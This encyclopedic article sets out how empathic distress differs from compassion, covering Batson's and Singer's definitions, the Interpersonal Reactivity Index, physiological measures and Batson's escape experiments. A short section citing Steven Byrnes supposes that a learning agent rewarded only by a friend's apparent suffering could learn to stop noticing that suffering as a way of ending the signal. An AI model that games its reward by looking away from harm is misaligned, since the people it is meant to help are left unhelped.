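# Empathic distress and compassion as separate motives for responding to suffering

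## Sharing pain, being distressed by it, and caring about the sufferer

Empathic distress and compassion are two emotional responses to another person's suffering. Empathic distress is an aversive, self-focused reaction in which the observer is upset by the sight of the sufferer and wants to stop feeling upset. Compassion is warm concern for the sufferer and a wish for their suffering to be relieved. Psychologists and neuroscientists study the two together because the same sight can cause either response, and the two can lead to opposite behaviour.

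In *Perceptions and attitudes of Nursing students towards end-of-life care*, nursing students at a Ugandan hospital described comforting dying patients and trying to spare them pain. They also preferred to keep away when the patients' fragile condition overwhelmed them. Those who stayed did not always do so purely out of concern. They mentioned guilt at giving no care, and one did not want the relatives to think that the staff had done nothing.

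Matthieu Ricard's *Empathy Fatigue* draws the contrast more starkly by imagining two mothers responding to a child in hospital. One sits at the bedside, holds the child's hand and talks gently. The other cannot bear to look and paces the hallway. The second mother may well feel more than the first. The problem is that her feeling makes her want to get away from the child's suffering.

### Feeling as, by and for another person

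In *These Things Called Empathy* (2011), the social psychologist Daniel Batson uses an example to distinguish three responses to another person's suffering. A woman tells a friend over lunch that she is losing her job, and begins to cry. The friend may come to feel hurt and scared too, which is feeling *as* the other person feels. The friend may also feel distressed *by* the woman's state, becoming anxious and uneasy partly because the tears are upsetting and partly because there has been talk of job cuts at the friend's own workplace. And the friend may feel sorry for her, which is feeling *for* the other.

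Shared affect is feeling what another person feels because they feel it. The neuroscientist Tania Singer has a stricter definition, restated in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025), with four conditions: the observer is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other person's, observing or imagining the other person caused it, and the observer knows that the other person is its source. The last condition is the self-other distinction, or keeping track of whether a feeling originates in oneself or in someone else. In *Empathy and compassion*, Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014) use the term emotion contagion for cases without this distinction, which already occur in babies.

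Empathic distress is feeling distressed by another person's state. Questionnaires and older papers call it "personal distress". Compassion is feeling for the other person. Researchers usually measure it as "empathic concern", the label that questionnaires and helping experiments give to other-focused feelings such as sympathy and tenderness. Concern need not match the sufferer's emotion. For example, when a woman is scared, her friend can feel sad for her without being scared.

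The word "empathy" has covered every one of these states. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into"; before that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, writers mostly said "sympathy". Batson counts eight current uses, among them knowing what someone thinks, mimicking their posture and imagining oneself in their place. Three of the eight matter most for responses to suffering:

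| State | Batson's term | Singer's term | Other authors' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared affect | feeling as another feels | empathy | sympathy (Hume, Adam Smith); affective empathy (Zahn-Waxler) |
| Empathic distress | personal distress | empathic distress | empathy (Krebs) |
| Compassion | empathy, empathic concern | compassion | sympathy (Eisenberg); pity or compassion (Hume, Adam Smith); sympathetic distress (Hoffman) |

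Much of the apparent disagreement about empathy comes from different uses of the word. Batson's best-known claim is that empathy produces altruistic motivation, while the psychologist Paul Bloom is known for arguing against empathy. But Batson means concern, whereas Bloom told Allyson Kirkpatrick in *The Trouble with Empathy* that he means "feeling what they feel", which is shared affect. Bloom does not object to concern. In an essay that The Dish excerpted in *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014), he says that compassion for a close friend whose child has drowned involves love and a desire to help but need not mirror the friend's anguish.

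Batson and the primatologist Frans de Waal disagree about more than terminology. In a comment on Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), de Waal wrote that another's situation becomes partly our own and "resonates within us", so the distinction between self and other is secondary. Batson replied that this makes feeling as the other feels necessary for feeling for them, and he doubted that it is. He gave the counterexample of an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing that a bystander could share, though the bystander can still be concerned. The example shows that concern can arise without matching emotion, but not how often concern grows out of shared emotion in the more usual case, when the sufferer is awake and crying.

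### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on empathic distress and compassion often treat three claims as one: that the two feel different, have different goals, and depend on different brain systems. Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, include a diagram in which empathy for suffering splits into two branches. One branch lists other-related emotion, good health, a motive to help, and positive feelings such as love. The other lists self-related emotion, stress, burnout, and withdrawal. The diagram is useful for stating a hypothesis, but it combines so many differences that readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

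Klimecki and Singer associate compassion with positive emotion. Batson says only that concern matches how the other person is faring, so concern for someone in trouble is a negative emotion. Singer also lists sorrow among the feelings that compassion involves. If compassion can feel bad, an observer's report of feeling bad doesn't show whether they are experiencing compassion or empathic distress. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whom the bad feeling is about.

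Batson distinguishes motives by what a person ultimately wants. If the ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare, he calls the motive altruistic. If it is to relieve one's own distress, he calls it egoistic, even when the person pursues it by helping. We can't tell which goal a person has from a single kind act, but we can learn more by seeing what they do when there is an easier way to reach one goal but not the other. Batson's experiments therefore gave observers an easy way to escape the situation, which could relieve their own distress but would not help the sufferer.

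In one study, the same people were trained first in sharing pain and then in compassion. Klimecki and Singer infer from it that the two rely on separate brain circuits.

Empathic distress and compassion could differ in feeling, in goal or in brain circuitry without differing in the other two. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, quoted in *Compassion* (Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, 2010), held that a compassionate person feels personal distress at another's suffering and wants to ameliorate it. On that view, an unpleasant feeling very like empathic distress comes with a goal of helping. Conversely, disgust at a wound and dread at a scream feel quite different, but leaving the room ends both. Two tasks may engage different brain regions merely because one calls for picturing an injury and the other for remembering a loved person, even if the observer wants the same thing in both. And a single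 circuit might drive both helping and avoidance, depending on what the person has learned to do about an unpleasant signal.

If "empathic distress" is defined partly as a wish to withdraw, then it is true by definition that distressed people want to withdraw. Researchers can test the claim only if they can identify the distress without relying on who leaves.

### How shared affect can lead to helping or escape

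Sharing another person's feelings can develop into either distress or concern, and which one develops determines whether escape will satisfy the observer. Escape means ending one's exposure to the suffering without relieving it, by leaving, looking away or thinking of something else.

Suppose a nurse winces at a patient's pain. If the nurse's attention shifts to the wince, the nurse's own discomfort becomes the problem. Batson compares this to a passenger who catches other people's nervousness on a rough flight and feels less for anyone else the more they dwell on their own nervousness. A distressed nurse can get relief either by treating the pain or by finding a reason to leave. If the nurse's attention stays on the patient, and the nurse values the patient's welfare, the result is concern. In that case, leaving would not achieve what the nurse wants, because the patient would still be in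 pain. The concern may fade after an hour of other work, but the original goal would still be unmet.

According to Batson, there is considerable evidence that distress motivates helping, but this motive disappears when there is an easier way to escape the distress. A person on a ward or in a laboratory who helps when there is no way out could therefore be acting from distress or compassion.

Researchers differ on what turns shared affect into distress. Singer emphasizes the self-other distinction, arguing that when sharing becomes intense enough to blur it, the other's suffering becomes one's own burden. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* gives two triggers, a failing self-other distinction and the intensity of the negative feeling itself. Batson's account requires neither blurring nor sharing, so a nurse who knows the pain is the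 patient's may still find the sound of it unbearable.

Some people, in some situations, seem able to feel compassion without first sharing the sufferer's feelings. Singer thinks that empathy usually comes first in people without special training, but that a highly practised meditator such as Ricard can respond with compassion directly.

### Compassion as an emotion in its own right

Goetz and colleagues offer the fullest argument that compassion is more than a by-product of distress. They define it as a feeling that arises from witnessing suffering and makes the witness want to help. They argue that it is a distinct emotion, with its own triggers, way of appraising a situation, outward signals and bodily response. On one rival view, compassion is just a name for distress caught from the sufferer, in which case a compassionate person's face and body should resemble those of someone in pain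 or afraid. On another, it is a variety or blend of love and sadness. Goetz and colleagues answer that compassion responds to other people's losses, whereas sadness responds to one's own and love mostly responds to good things. They cite Darwin's remark that a mother may passionately love her sleeping infant without feeling any sympathy for it at that moment.

Goetz and colleagues begin their evolutionary case with parenthood. Human infants need care for an unusually long time, and parents who were moved to act by a child's suffering would have raised more surviving offspring. Researchers link affiliative reward, the rewarding quality of closeness to and care for others, to circuits that support parenting and bonding. Goetz and colleagues add that people would have preferred compassionate mates, and compassionate partners for cooperation outside the family. The argument about mates relies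 partly on the idea that compassionate partners are more faithful, which they admit is untested. These arguments explain why a caring state would have been useful, but they do not establish that it has a mechanism of its own, since selection might have achieved much the same result by making distress harder to shake off.

In the model of Goetz and colleagues, compassion depends on appraisals, the judgements a person makes, often very quickly, about what an event means for them. Another's suffering leads to compassion when the sufferer matters to the observer and is not to blame, and when the observer feels able to cope. If one of these judgements changes, a different emotion results. An enemy's suffering may bring pleasure. A student who fails an exam without having studied gets less compassion than one who worked hard, and people who seem to have brought trouble on themselves tend to provoke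 anger. An observer who feels unable to cope becomes distressed. The observer must also see the sufferer as separate, because the more the sufferer's loss counts as the observer's own, the more the response shifts towards sadness, distress or fear.

Coping is the judgement that bears most directly on whether people help or escape. It depends partly on emotion regulation, which is changing the strength, length or kind of an emotion, for example by shifting attention. Another form of regulation is reappraisal, which means reinterpreting what caused the emotion. A nurse who finds a patient's groans hard to bear might come to hear them as information about the dose. The theory predicts that tiredness or mental overload will move people from compassion to distress, so the same nurse might stay with the patient at the start of a shift and avoid the room at the end of it. It also treats distress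 as useful, because it signals that one doesn't have the capacity to help just now. Goetz and colleagues could cite a meta-analysis of dozens of studies on blame, in which people felt less sympathy for those who had more control over the source of their suffering. They had only indirect support for the role of coping, chiefly that people who say they regulate their emotions well also report more compassion and less distress. No study had then examined the link itself.

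### Why a learning agent faces the same choice

A reward signal is the number, or brain signal, that training pushes a learning system to increase. A steering system is the part of a brain or artificial agent that sends such signals, as distinct from the part that learns from them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, places the human steering system mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants to know how it makes people care about one another because someone may one day build an artificial agent that learns in a similar way. Reward in this sense is an event inside the agent. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal in its brain, not the cheese. *Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, defines Sympathy Reward as reward when a friend seems to feel good and punishment when a friend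 seems to feel bad. Because the punishment depends on how the friend seems to feel, it stops if the friend recovers, but also if the agent looks away, thinks of something else or convinces itself that the friend is fine. Learning strengthens whatever made the punishment stop, so an agent guided only by this punishment will learn to help when helping is the easier way to end it, and to stop noticing the friend's distress when that is easier.

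## Measuring distress and concern separately

Psychologists have mostly relied on self-report to measure distress and concern independently of whether people leave or help. Some studies also record heart rate, skin conductance and facial expressions.

### Rating emotion words in the moment

The simplest method is to show participants someone in need and then ask how strongly they felt each emotion on a list. Ratings of "alarmed", "upset", "worried", "disturbed", "distressed" and "troubled" count towards distress. Ratings of "sympathetic", "moved", "compassionate", "tender", "warm" and "softhearted" count towards concern.

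*Distress and empathy* (Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade, 1987) reviewed factor analyses of such ratings. Factor analysis finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person. The distress words formed one group and the concern words another, which Batson and his co-authors took as evidence for two qualitatively distinct emotions.

Even if distress and concern are distinct, people who say they were very upset tend to say they were very sympathetic too. Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, found a correlation of .78 between ratings of the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a pre-test, the same kind of adjectives had split cleanly into two components. But the statistical method they used there forces the components to be uncorrelated, so the split is not evidence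 that people feel one emotion without the other.

Distress and concern are still worth distinguishing because the balance between them depended on the kind of suffering in the experiment by Fabi and colleagues. The researchers showed 58 students pictures of people who were described as having just lost their mother, having violent chest pain, or being fine. After adjusting for ratings of the neutral pictures, concern exceeded distress by 1.44 points on an eight-point scale when the person was grieving, while distress exceeded concern by 0.65 points when the person had chest pain. Students who reacted strongly on one rating usually reacted strongly on the other as well. *Personality and Socialization Correlates of Vicarious Emotional Responding* (Eisenberg, Fabes and colleagues, 1991) suggests one reason for this overlap is that some people are more emotional in general and score higher on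 everything.

A harder problem is that an adjective does not specify whom the feeling is about. A bystander can be alarmed on behalf of a man having a heart attack. Eisenberg and her co-authors note that people seem to read "distressed" as a word for sympathetic concern when the situation is sad. In earlier studies, participants who reported distress in such situations tended to describe themselves as generally sympathetic, not as prone to personal distress. Eisenberg's team therefore changed the item on their own list to "distressed about self".

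There are also problems with the words used to measure concern. In 1988 Fultz, Schaller and Cialdini argued that sadness is a third response to suffering, related to distress and concern but distinct from both. If so, a high concern score may partly reflect sadness, and a sad person may help in order to feel better. Niezink, Siero and colleagues proposed in *Empathic concern* (2012), based on nine studies with 1,273 participants, that the usual six adjectives measure two emotions, tenderness and sympathy. In *Tenderness and sympathy*, Lishner, Batson and Huss found in two experiments that people feel sympathy in response to a current need and tenderness in response to vulnerability, even when nothing is wrong.

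In *Empathic Concern Is Part of a More General Communal Emotion*, Zickfeld, Schubert and colleagues (2017) used 16 studies with 2,918 participants to explore whether concern belongs to the broader emotion of being moved, which people also feel at reunions and acts of kindness. "Moved" is one of the standard adjectives for measuring concern, so someone could score high on it at a wedding, where nobody needs help. Sympathy is the more relevant half of the score for research on helping, because it depends on somebody needing help.

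### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

Adjective ratings describe one moment. To measure how people usually respond, most researchers use the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire that Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, built from a pool of more than 50 statements. Respondents rate how well each of 28 statements describes them, from 0 to 4. The statements form four scales of seven:

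- Perspective-taking: trying to see a disagreement from everybody's side, or imagining oneself in another's place before criticising them.
- Fantasy: getting caught up in the feelings of characters in novels and films.
- Empathic concern: having tender feelings for less fortunate people, or feeling protective towards someone who is being exploited.
- Personal distress: going to pieces or feeling helpless when a situation becomes tense.

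Davis tested the final version on more than 1,100 students in Texas. The four-factor structure held for both sexes, and a smaller group gave fairly similar answers when they repeated the questionnaire two months later. Concern and personal distress were almost unrelated, with correlations of .11 among men and .01 among women.

That is far from the .78 that Fabi and colleagues found for feelings in the moment. The content of the personal distress scale may account for part of the gap. The table below paraphrases the scale's seven items and gives the size of each item's loading, regardless of sign. A loading measures how closely the answers to an item follow the factor that the scale is meant to measure.

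| Personal distress item | Loading, men | Loading, women |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to lose control in emergencies | .88 | .79 |
| Goes to pieces on seeing someone who badly needs help in an emergency | .77 | .64 |
| Usually deals well with emergencies (reversed) | .70 | .72 |
| Feels apprehensive in emergencies | .52 | .69 |
| Finds tense emotional situations scary | .47 | .50 |
| Tends to stay calm on seeing someone get hurt (reversed) | .35 | .38 |
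| Sometimes feels helpless in very emotional situations | .26 | .31 |

The four items with the highest loadings are all about emergencies. Only two of the seven items mention another person in trouble, and one of them, about seeing someone get hurt, has a low loading. A person could therefore score high by panicking in emergencies where nobody else is in trouble.

Davis's longer draft contained statements closer to empathic distress as psychologists define it. One described being too uncomfortable with a depressed friend to really talk to them. It loaded weakly on the distress factor, especially among women (.12), and Davis left it out of the final version. Another, about whether other people's misfortunes disturb the respondent, sounds like a plain statement of distress at suffering. Davis had listed it among the distress items, but answers to it grouped with answers to the concern items,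 and it now counts towards the concern scale.

The personal distress scale therefore seems to measure poor composure under pressure more than an aversive reaction to suffering. It suits research on bystanders, such as *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, better than research on nurses who avoid a dying patient's room. A paramedic who stays calm in a crisis might still dread being with someone who is dying slowly and quietly.

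The scales also predict momentary feelings poorly. Earlier studies that Fabi and colleagues cite found correlations of about .26 to .35 between people's usual concern and their concern for a particular sufferer. In their own experiment, neither trait improved the prediction of momentary concern or distress, though the students' mood beforehand did. With 58 participants, they could easily have missed a correlation of .25, so the result is weak evidence that the traits make no difference.

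Recent work has also raised doubts about how well the questionnaire works in different populations. *How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?* includes a comparison of Chinese and Indonesian respondents on a 22-item version. The four-scale model had a comparative fit index of .67, below the .90 that researchers usually want, and the results did not support ranking the two countries by their average scores. The reliability coefficient alpha, which is near 1 when people answer the items on a scale consistently, was as low as .43 for fantasy in the Indonesian sample. Personal distress was the most reliable scale, with alphas of .71 and .77. In an adolescent sample in *The Role of Empathy in Alcohol Use of Bullying Perpetrators and Victims*, alpha was only .115 for concern and .378 for personal distress. When alpha is this low, the answers to a scale's seven items are barely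 related, so a researcher can learn very little about a respondent from their total.

In young adults, higher scores on the concern scale go with more self-reported prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to benefit others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How do childhood abuse and neglect affect prosocial behavior?*, surveyed 1,569 Chinese students and found that prosocial behaviour correlated .35 with concern, .34 with perspective-taking and .09 with fantasy. Its correlation with personal distress was −.08, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Empathic Concern on Mental Health*, found a correlation of .33 for concern among 1,355 students. Workman, Padilla-Walker and colleagues (2025), in *When helping hurts*, reported .56 among 438 young Americans, and .51 for prosocial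 behaviour towards strangers alone.

All three studies measured both concern and helping by questionnaire. People who like to think of themselves as soft-hearted will probably also describe themselves as generous, which raises the correlation. Chen and Wang's measure of helping even includes a statement about feeling good when comforting someone, which is partly a report of emotion. These correlations show that people describe themselves consistently, but they are much weaker evidence that concerned people do more for others.

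Workman and colleagues also asked about "compulsive helping", meaning helping that harms the helper, for example through neglect of important tasks. It was unrelated to concern (.06) and modestly related to anxiety (.21). They did not measure personal distress, but the result suggests that some people who help a great deal are not acting out of concern.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and facial expression

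Bodily measures are attractive because people can't easily adjust them to look kind. The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues reasoned that heart rate slows when someone takes in information from their surroundings and speeds up when someone is anxious about their own welfare. Concern directs attention to the sufferer, so heart rate should slow during concern and speed up during distress.

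Skin conductance, the ease with which a small current passes through the skin, rises with arousal. People describe distress as more intense than sympathy, so Eisenberg's group expected conductance to be higher during distress. They were less sure of this marker because intense sympathy might raise it too.

In *Differentiation of Personal Distress and Sympathy in Children and Adults* (Eisenberg, Schaller and colleagues, 1988), third graders, sixth graders and adults went through one procedure designed to induce sympathy and another designed to induce distress. Heart-rate changes, self-reports, and facial expressions of sadness and sympathy differed between the two procedures. Facial expressions of distress did not, so they may not be a reliable measure of it.

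The 1991 experiment used two short films with 94 undergraduates. One showed a child with spina bifida struggling to walk during a therapy session. The other showed a young man picking up a hitchhiker, who says he cut up the last driver and will do the same to him. The students reported more sympathy during the first film (4.84 versus 3.53 on a seven-point scale) and more distress during the second (4.42 versus 2.56). Ratings of sadness, measured with a separate set of adjectives, hardly differed between the films. Skin conductance was higher during the hitchhiker's threat, and heart rate slowed as the child tried to walk.

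Heart rate did not reliably increase during the threat. Eisenberg and her colleagues suggest that the students were already aroused by then, since the minutes before the threat were frightening too. The adults showed little in their faces, but they looked away from the screen more often during the hitchhiker film. Looking away is already a form of escape, so it can't serve as an independent sign of distress.

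The markers distinguished between the films better than between people. Students whose hearts slowed during the first film reported somewhat more sympathy, but the correlation was only .22. Skin conductance during the second film correlated .24 with reported distress. Changes in students' heart rates were unrelated to their skin conductance in either film. Contrary to expectation, women who scored higher on Davis's concern scale had higher skin conductance during the moving parts of the spina bifida film (a correlation of .38). If skin conductance marks distress, these more compassionate women were also more distressed, but it is more likely that they were just more strongly moved.

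Using the hitchhiker film to induce distress is also a problem because the driver is in danger but not yet suffering. Viewers may simply be frightened, as they would be by any thriller, and the bodily signs of fear at a murderer may not appear when someone recoils from a crying patient. Davis's emergency items have the same weakness, since they also measure a reaction to threat rather than to suffering.

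The markers predict behaviour to some extent. *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children's Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding* (Eisenberg, 2017) summarises studies in which children watched a film about other children in need and then had a chance to help them or children like them. Those who helped more tended to show a slowing heart rate, lower skin conductance, and a sad or attentive face. Facial distress was associated with less helping, more clearly in children than in adults. Self-reports predicted helping better for older children and adults than for young children. Markers of distress were negatively related to helping in some of these studies and unrelated to it in others.

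Bodily measures can also detect distress that people won't report. Eisenberg describes boys whose parents disapproved of them showing negative emotion even when it was unlikely to hurt anyone. While watching a film about someone in need, these boys showed distress in their faces, heart rate and skin conductance, but reported little. She concludes that they felt distressed but did not want others to know.

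Fabi and colleagues tried to detect the motive directly by timing a hand movement. One second after each picture appeared, a tone signaled whether the student should push a lever, which made the picture recede, or pull it, which brought the picture closer. If distress prepares people to withdraw and concern prepares them to approach, students should have pushed faster after pictures of chest pain and pulled faster after pictures of grief. The direction of the movement made no difference. Students moved 8 or 9 milliseconds faster for each additional point of concern or distress they reported, which looks like an effect of arousal. The null result is evidence against a reflex to approach or withdraw that shows up in an unrelated task, but not against a considered decision to leave.

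### Why a single empathy score misleads

Many older studies gave each person one empathy score. A common test showed children pictures of a child in various situations and asked how they themselves felt. Davis objected that the score depended both on recognising the emotion in the picture and on reacting to it. The score also did not separate distress from concern. In 1982 Underwood and Moore combined the existing studies and found no relation between empathy and prosocial behaviour. Eisenberg and Miller later found that nearly all measures of empathy other than these picture-and-story tests were associated with prosocial behaviour.

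Even a reliable measure will mislead if it adds together two feelings that have opposite effects. In this invented example, six people see someone in need. Each has a concern score and a distress score, and the last column shows how many minutes they spend helping.

| Person | Concern | Distress | Total "empathy" | Minutes of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
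| Cai | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Dee | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Eli | 6 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Fay | 6 | 6 | 12 | 16 |

Among people with equal concern, those with more distress help less. Ben has the same concern as Ana and two more points of distress, and he helps for two minutes less. The same holds for Fay and Eli. Dee has four more points of distress than Cai and helps for four minutes less. Each point of distress reduces helping by one minute, and each point of concern increases it by two. The correlation between distress and helping is still exactly zero, because the more distressed people in this group also tend to be more concerned (the correlation is .50), and the two effects cancel out. A researcher who looked only at distress and helping would wrongly conclude that distress is harmless.

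The total score predicts helping less well. Ben and Cai have the same total, but Cai helps for six minutes longer. Dee's total is well above Cai's, but she helps less.

The survey by Chen and colleagues contains a mild version of this pattern. Concern and personal distress correlated at .134, and their correlations with prosocial behaviour were .347 and −.079. Among people with equal concern, the estimated relation between distress and helping is (−.079 − .347 × .134) / (1 − .134²) = −.13. Adjusting for concern therefore makes distress a somewhat stronger predictor of not helping, though still a weak one. Adjusting for distress raises the figure for concern slightly, from .35 to .36.

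The same arithmetic can exaggerate the effect of distress. Suppose that momentary ratings of concern and distress correlate at .78, as they did for Fabi and colleagues, and that concern correlates .35 with helping while distress doesn't correlate with it. The calculation then gives distress a weight of −.70, which makes it look like a powerful deterrent. But that figure describes people who are much more distressed than their level of concern would predict, and there are few of them when the two feelings overlap this much. Eisenberg (2000) makes a similar point about guilt and shame in *Emotion, Regulation, and Moral Development*. Studies that hold one constant while examining the other find sharp differences, but she suspects that the real distinction is less clear-cut because the two usually occur together.

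Helping scores can also combine different motives. Eisenberg's studies of preschool children separated spontaneous sharing from kind acts that another child or an adult had requested. Only the children who shared spontaneously tended to mention other people's needs when they reasoned about moral dilemmas. Those who often complied with requests tended to be unassertive and prone to personal distress. A total count of each child's kind acts would not have distinguished children who responded to a classmate's need from those who found it hard to refuse a request.

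## Experiments on whether people help or escape

To find out what a helper wants, psychologists watch what the helper does when one possible goal can be reached without the other. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the method with two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to wealthy Frank one morning. Frank wonders whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her loss of interest in Frank once she could go without him suggests that she had wanted the concert.

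### The logic of the escape design

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that concern, which he calls empathy, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to relieve the sufferer. Its best-known rival, the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, holds that people find the sight of suffering unpleasant and help in order to stop that feeling. Thomas Hobbes explained his own charity this way in the seventeenth century. According to an anecdote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, when someone asked him why he had given alms to a beggar, he answered that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's.

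Both sides accept that concern for a suffering person is usually unpleasant. They disagree about whether the concerned person helps in order to end that feeling. Batson and Shaw work out which actions would satisfy a person with each possible goal:

| Ultimate goal | Helping | Someone else helping | Leaving | Having a good excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one's own distress | Works if the suffering stops | Works if the suffering stops | Works | Doesn't work |
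| Avoid blame or guilt | Works, often even if the attempt fails | Works | Doesn't work | Works |
| Gain praise or pride | Works, often even if the attempt fails | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Relieve the sufferer | Works if the suffering stops | Works if the suffering stops | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |

To test whether people help to end their own discomfort or to relieve the sufferer, an experimenter can make leaving easy for some people and hard for others, and compare how many help. Both hypotheses predict that people who feel little concern should help less when leaving is easy, but they differ about people who feel a lot of concern. If those people want to end their own discomfort, they should also help less when leaving is easy. If they want the sufferer to be relieved, they should help about as often either way.

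### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues ran the best-known version in 1981 with 44 women in four groups of 11. Each woman watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts that Elaine was clearly uncomfortable and, after the second trial, told an assistant that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she would.

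The researchers had told half the women that they would watch only two trials, so a woman who refused could leave at once. The other half expected to watch all ten, so refusing meant watching eight more. To vary how concerned the women felt for Elaine, the researchers showed each of them a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. The answers were either very similar to those the woman herself had given some weeks earlier or very different. The table shows how many women in each group agreed to take the shocks.

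| | Two trials to watch (easy escape) | Ten trials to watch (difficult escape) |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (less concern) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine seems similar (more concern) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

When they were free to leave, most women who thought Elaine was unlike them did so, while most who thought she was like them took the shocks.

Some parts of this result are more secure than others. Among women who could leave easily, 10 helped a similar Elaine and 2 helped a different one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 500. The evidence that escape affected women with less concern is weaker. Seven of them helped when leaving was hard and 2 when it was easy, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 12. Batson's hypothesis also depends on finding no difference between the two groups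 who thought Elaine was similar. With only 11 women in each, a true drop of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The later experiments with the same design are therefore important, and Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen in all.

Varying similarity is also an imprecise way to vary concern. A woman who thinks Elaine is like her may like her more, or imagine receiving the shocks herself. In a 1975 experiment by Dennis Krebs, people who watched someone similar to themselves undergo something painful were more physiologically aroused and felt worse while waiting for the pain to start. Similarity may therefore have raised distress along with concern. Greater distress alone would not explain the result, since people who want to end their distress have a reason to leave when they can.

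Batson's team addressed the problem in a second experiment, also published in 1981, by changing how participants understood their own feelings instead of changing how Elaine was described. Participants took a placebo that the researchers described as a drug with an emotional side effect. Those who expected a feeling much like concern could attribute any warmth they felt to the drug, and would conclude that Elaine's plight had mostly upset them. Those who expected a feeling much like distress would conclude that they mostly felt concern for her. Making escape easy reduced helping among people who thought Elaine's plight had mainly upset them, but not among those who thought they mainly felt concern. Similarity can't explain this difference, because everyone saw the same victim. But the placebo worked on people's beliefs about their emotions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling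 itself or the person's interpretation of it guides the decision to help.

In 1982 Miho Toi and Batson replaced the person receiving shocks with a student who had fallen behind after a car accident. They varied concern by asking some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Escape was difficult for participants who expected to see her in class again. The results followed the same pattern, which therefore does not depend on electric shocks or on having to watch a screen.

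### When distress makes people help, and when concern is not enough

In three further studies published in 1983, Batson, O'Quin and colleagues compared people by the emotion they reported feeling most. Those who mainly felt concern tended to help whether or not they could leave easily, while those who mainly felt distress helped less when leaving was easy.

Distress still often led people to help. According to the account of the second study in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, when participants had to watch every trial, those who mainly felt distress were more likely to help than those who mainly felt concern. Batson and his colleagues concluded that the distressed participants helped so that they would not have to watch the remaining trials. The 7 women who took shocks for an Elaine unlike themselves in 1981 may have helped for the same reason.

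Batson and Shaw expect distressed people to do whatever ends their distress most easily, so quick help should be common even among people who feel little concern. Giving a beggar a coin, for example, takes a moment, whereas crossing the road to avoid him takes longer and may not end the distress. Distressed helpers also have a reason to help effectively, because their discomfort continues until the suffering stops, whereas someone who helps for praise can stop after a visible attempt. A distressed visitor might therefore help a patient as well as a concerned one would, at least while the visitor can't leave.

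In the third of the 1983 studies, the researchers made helping less attractive by telling participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a lot of concern then helped less when escape was easy. Batson's hypothesis can explain this, because it holds that concern creates a motive that other motives can outweigh. A person may truly want Elaine's suffering to end and still want even more to avoid severe pain.

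The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Batson can say that concerned people who stay acted on an altruistic motive, and that those who leave had a selfish motive that outweighed it. A stricter test would measure how concerned someone is and predict how burdensome helping would have to become before they stopped.

Batson and Shaw also describe what happens to concern when helping requires too great a sacrifice. The motive to help may slowly fade, or the person may deny that the sufferer needs help or come to think less of them. Each of these removes the concern without relieving the sufferer.

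### Leaving the room without forgetting the victim

All these experiments depend on the assumption that people who leave will soon stop feeling bad. This may be true of a distressed observer but not of a concerned one, who might expect to go on thinking about Elaine. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of leaving one's own mother in grave distress, which few people would expect to forget. If concerned people expect to keep feeling bad after they leave, then helping is the only way to end the feeling, and they will help even though they could leave. A purely selfish wish to avoid feeling bad later would then produce the same results as altruism.

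Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this objection in *Altruism or psychological escape* by varying how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concern was associated with helping even when participants expected this to be easy. This is the most direct evidence against the objection. However, it comes from responses to strangers in a laboratory, and people may well be less willing to believe they could forget a parent or a child.

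A related difficulty is that the pain people avoid by helping need not come from the sight of suffering. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville argued that saving a baby about to fall into a fire has no merit, because self-preservation drives us to avoid the pain that letting it fall would cause us. In-Mind's *Altruism* treats this as an example of arousal reduction, whereas Batson and Shaw treat it as avoiding guilt or shame. The two explanations call for different tests, because a person who escapes the sight of suffering may still feel guilty about having left.

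### Blame, praise, joy and mood

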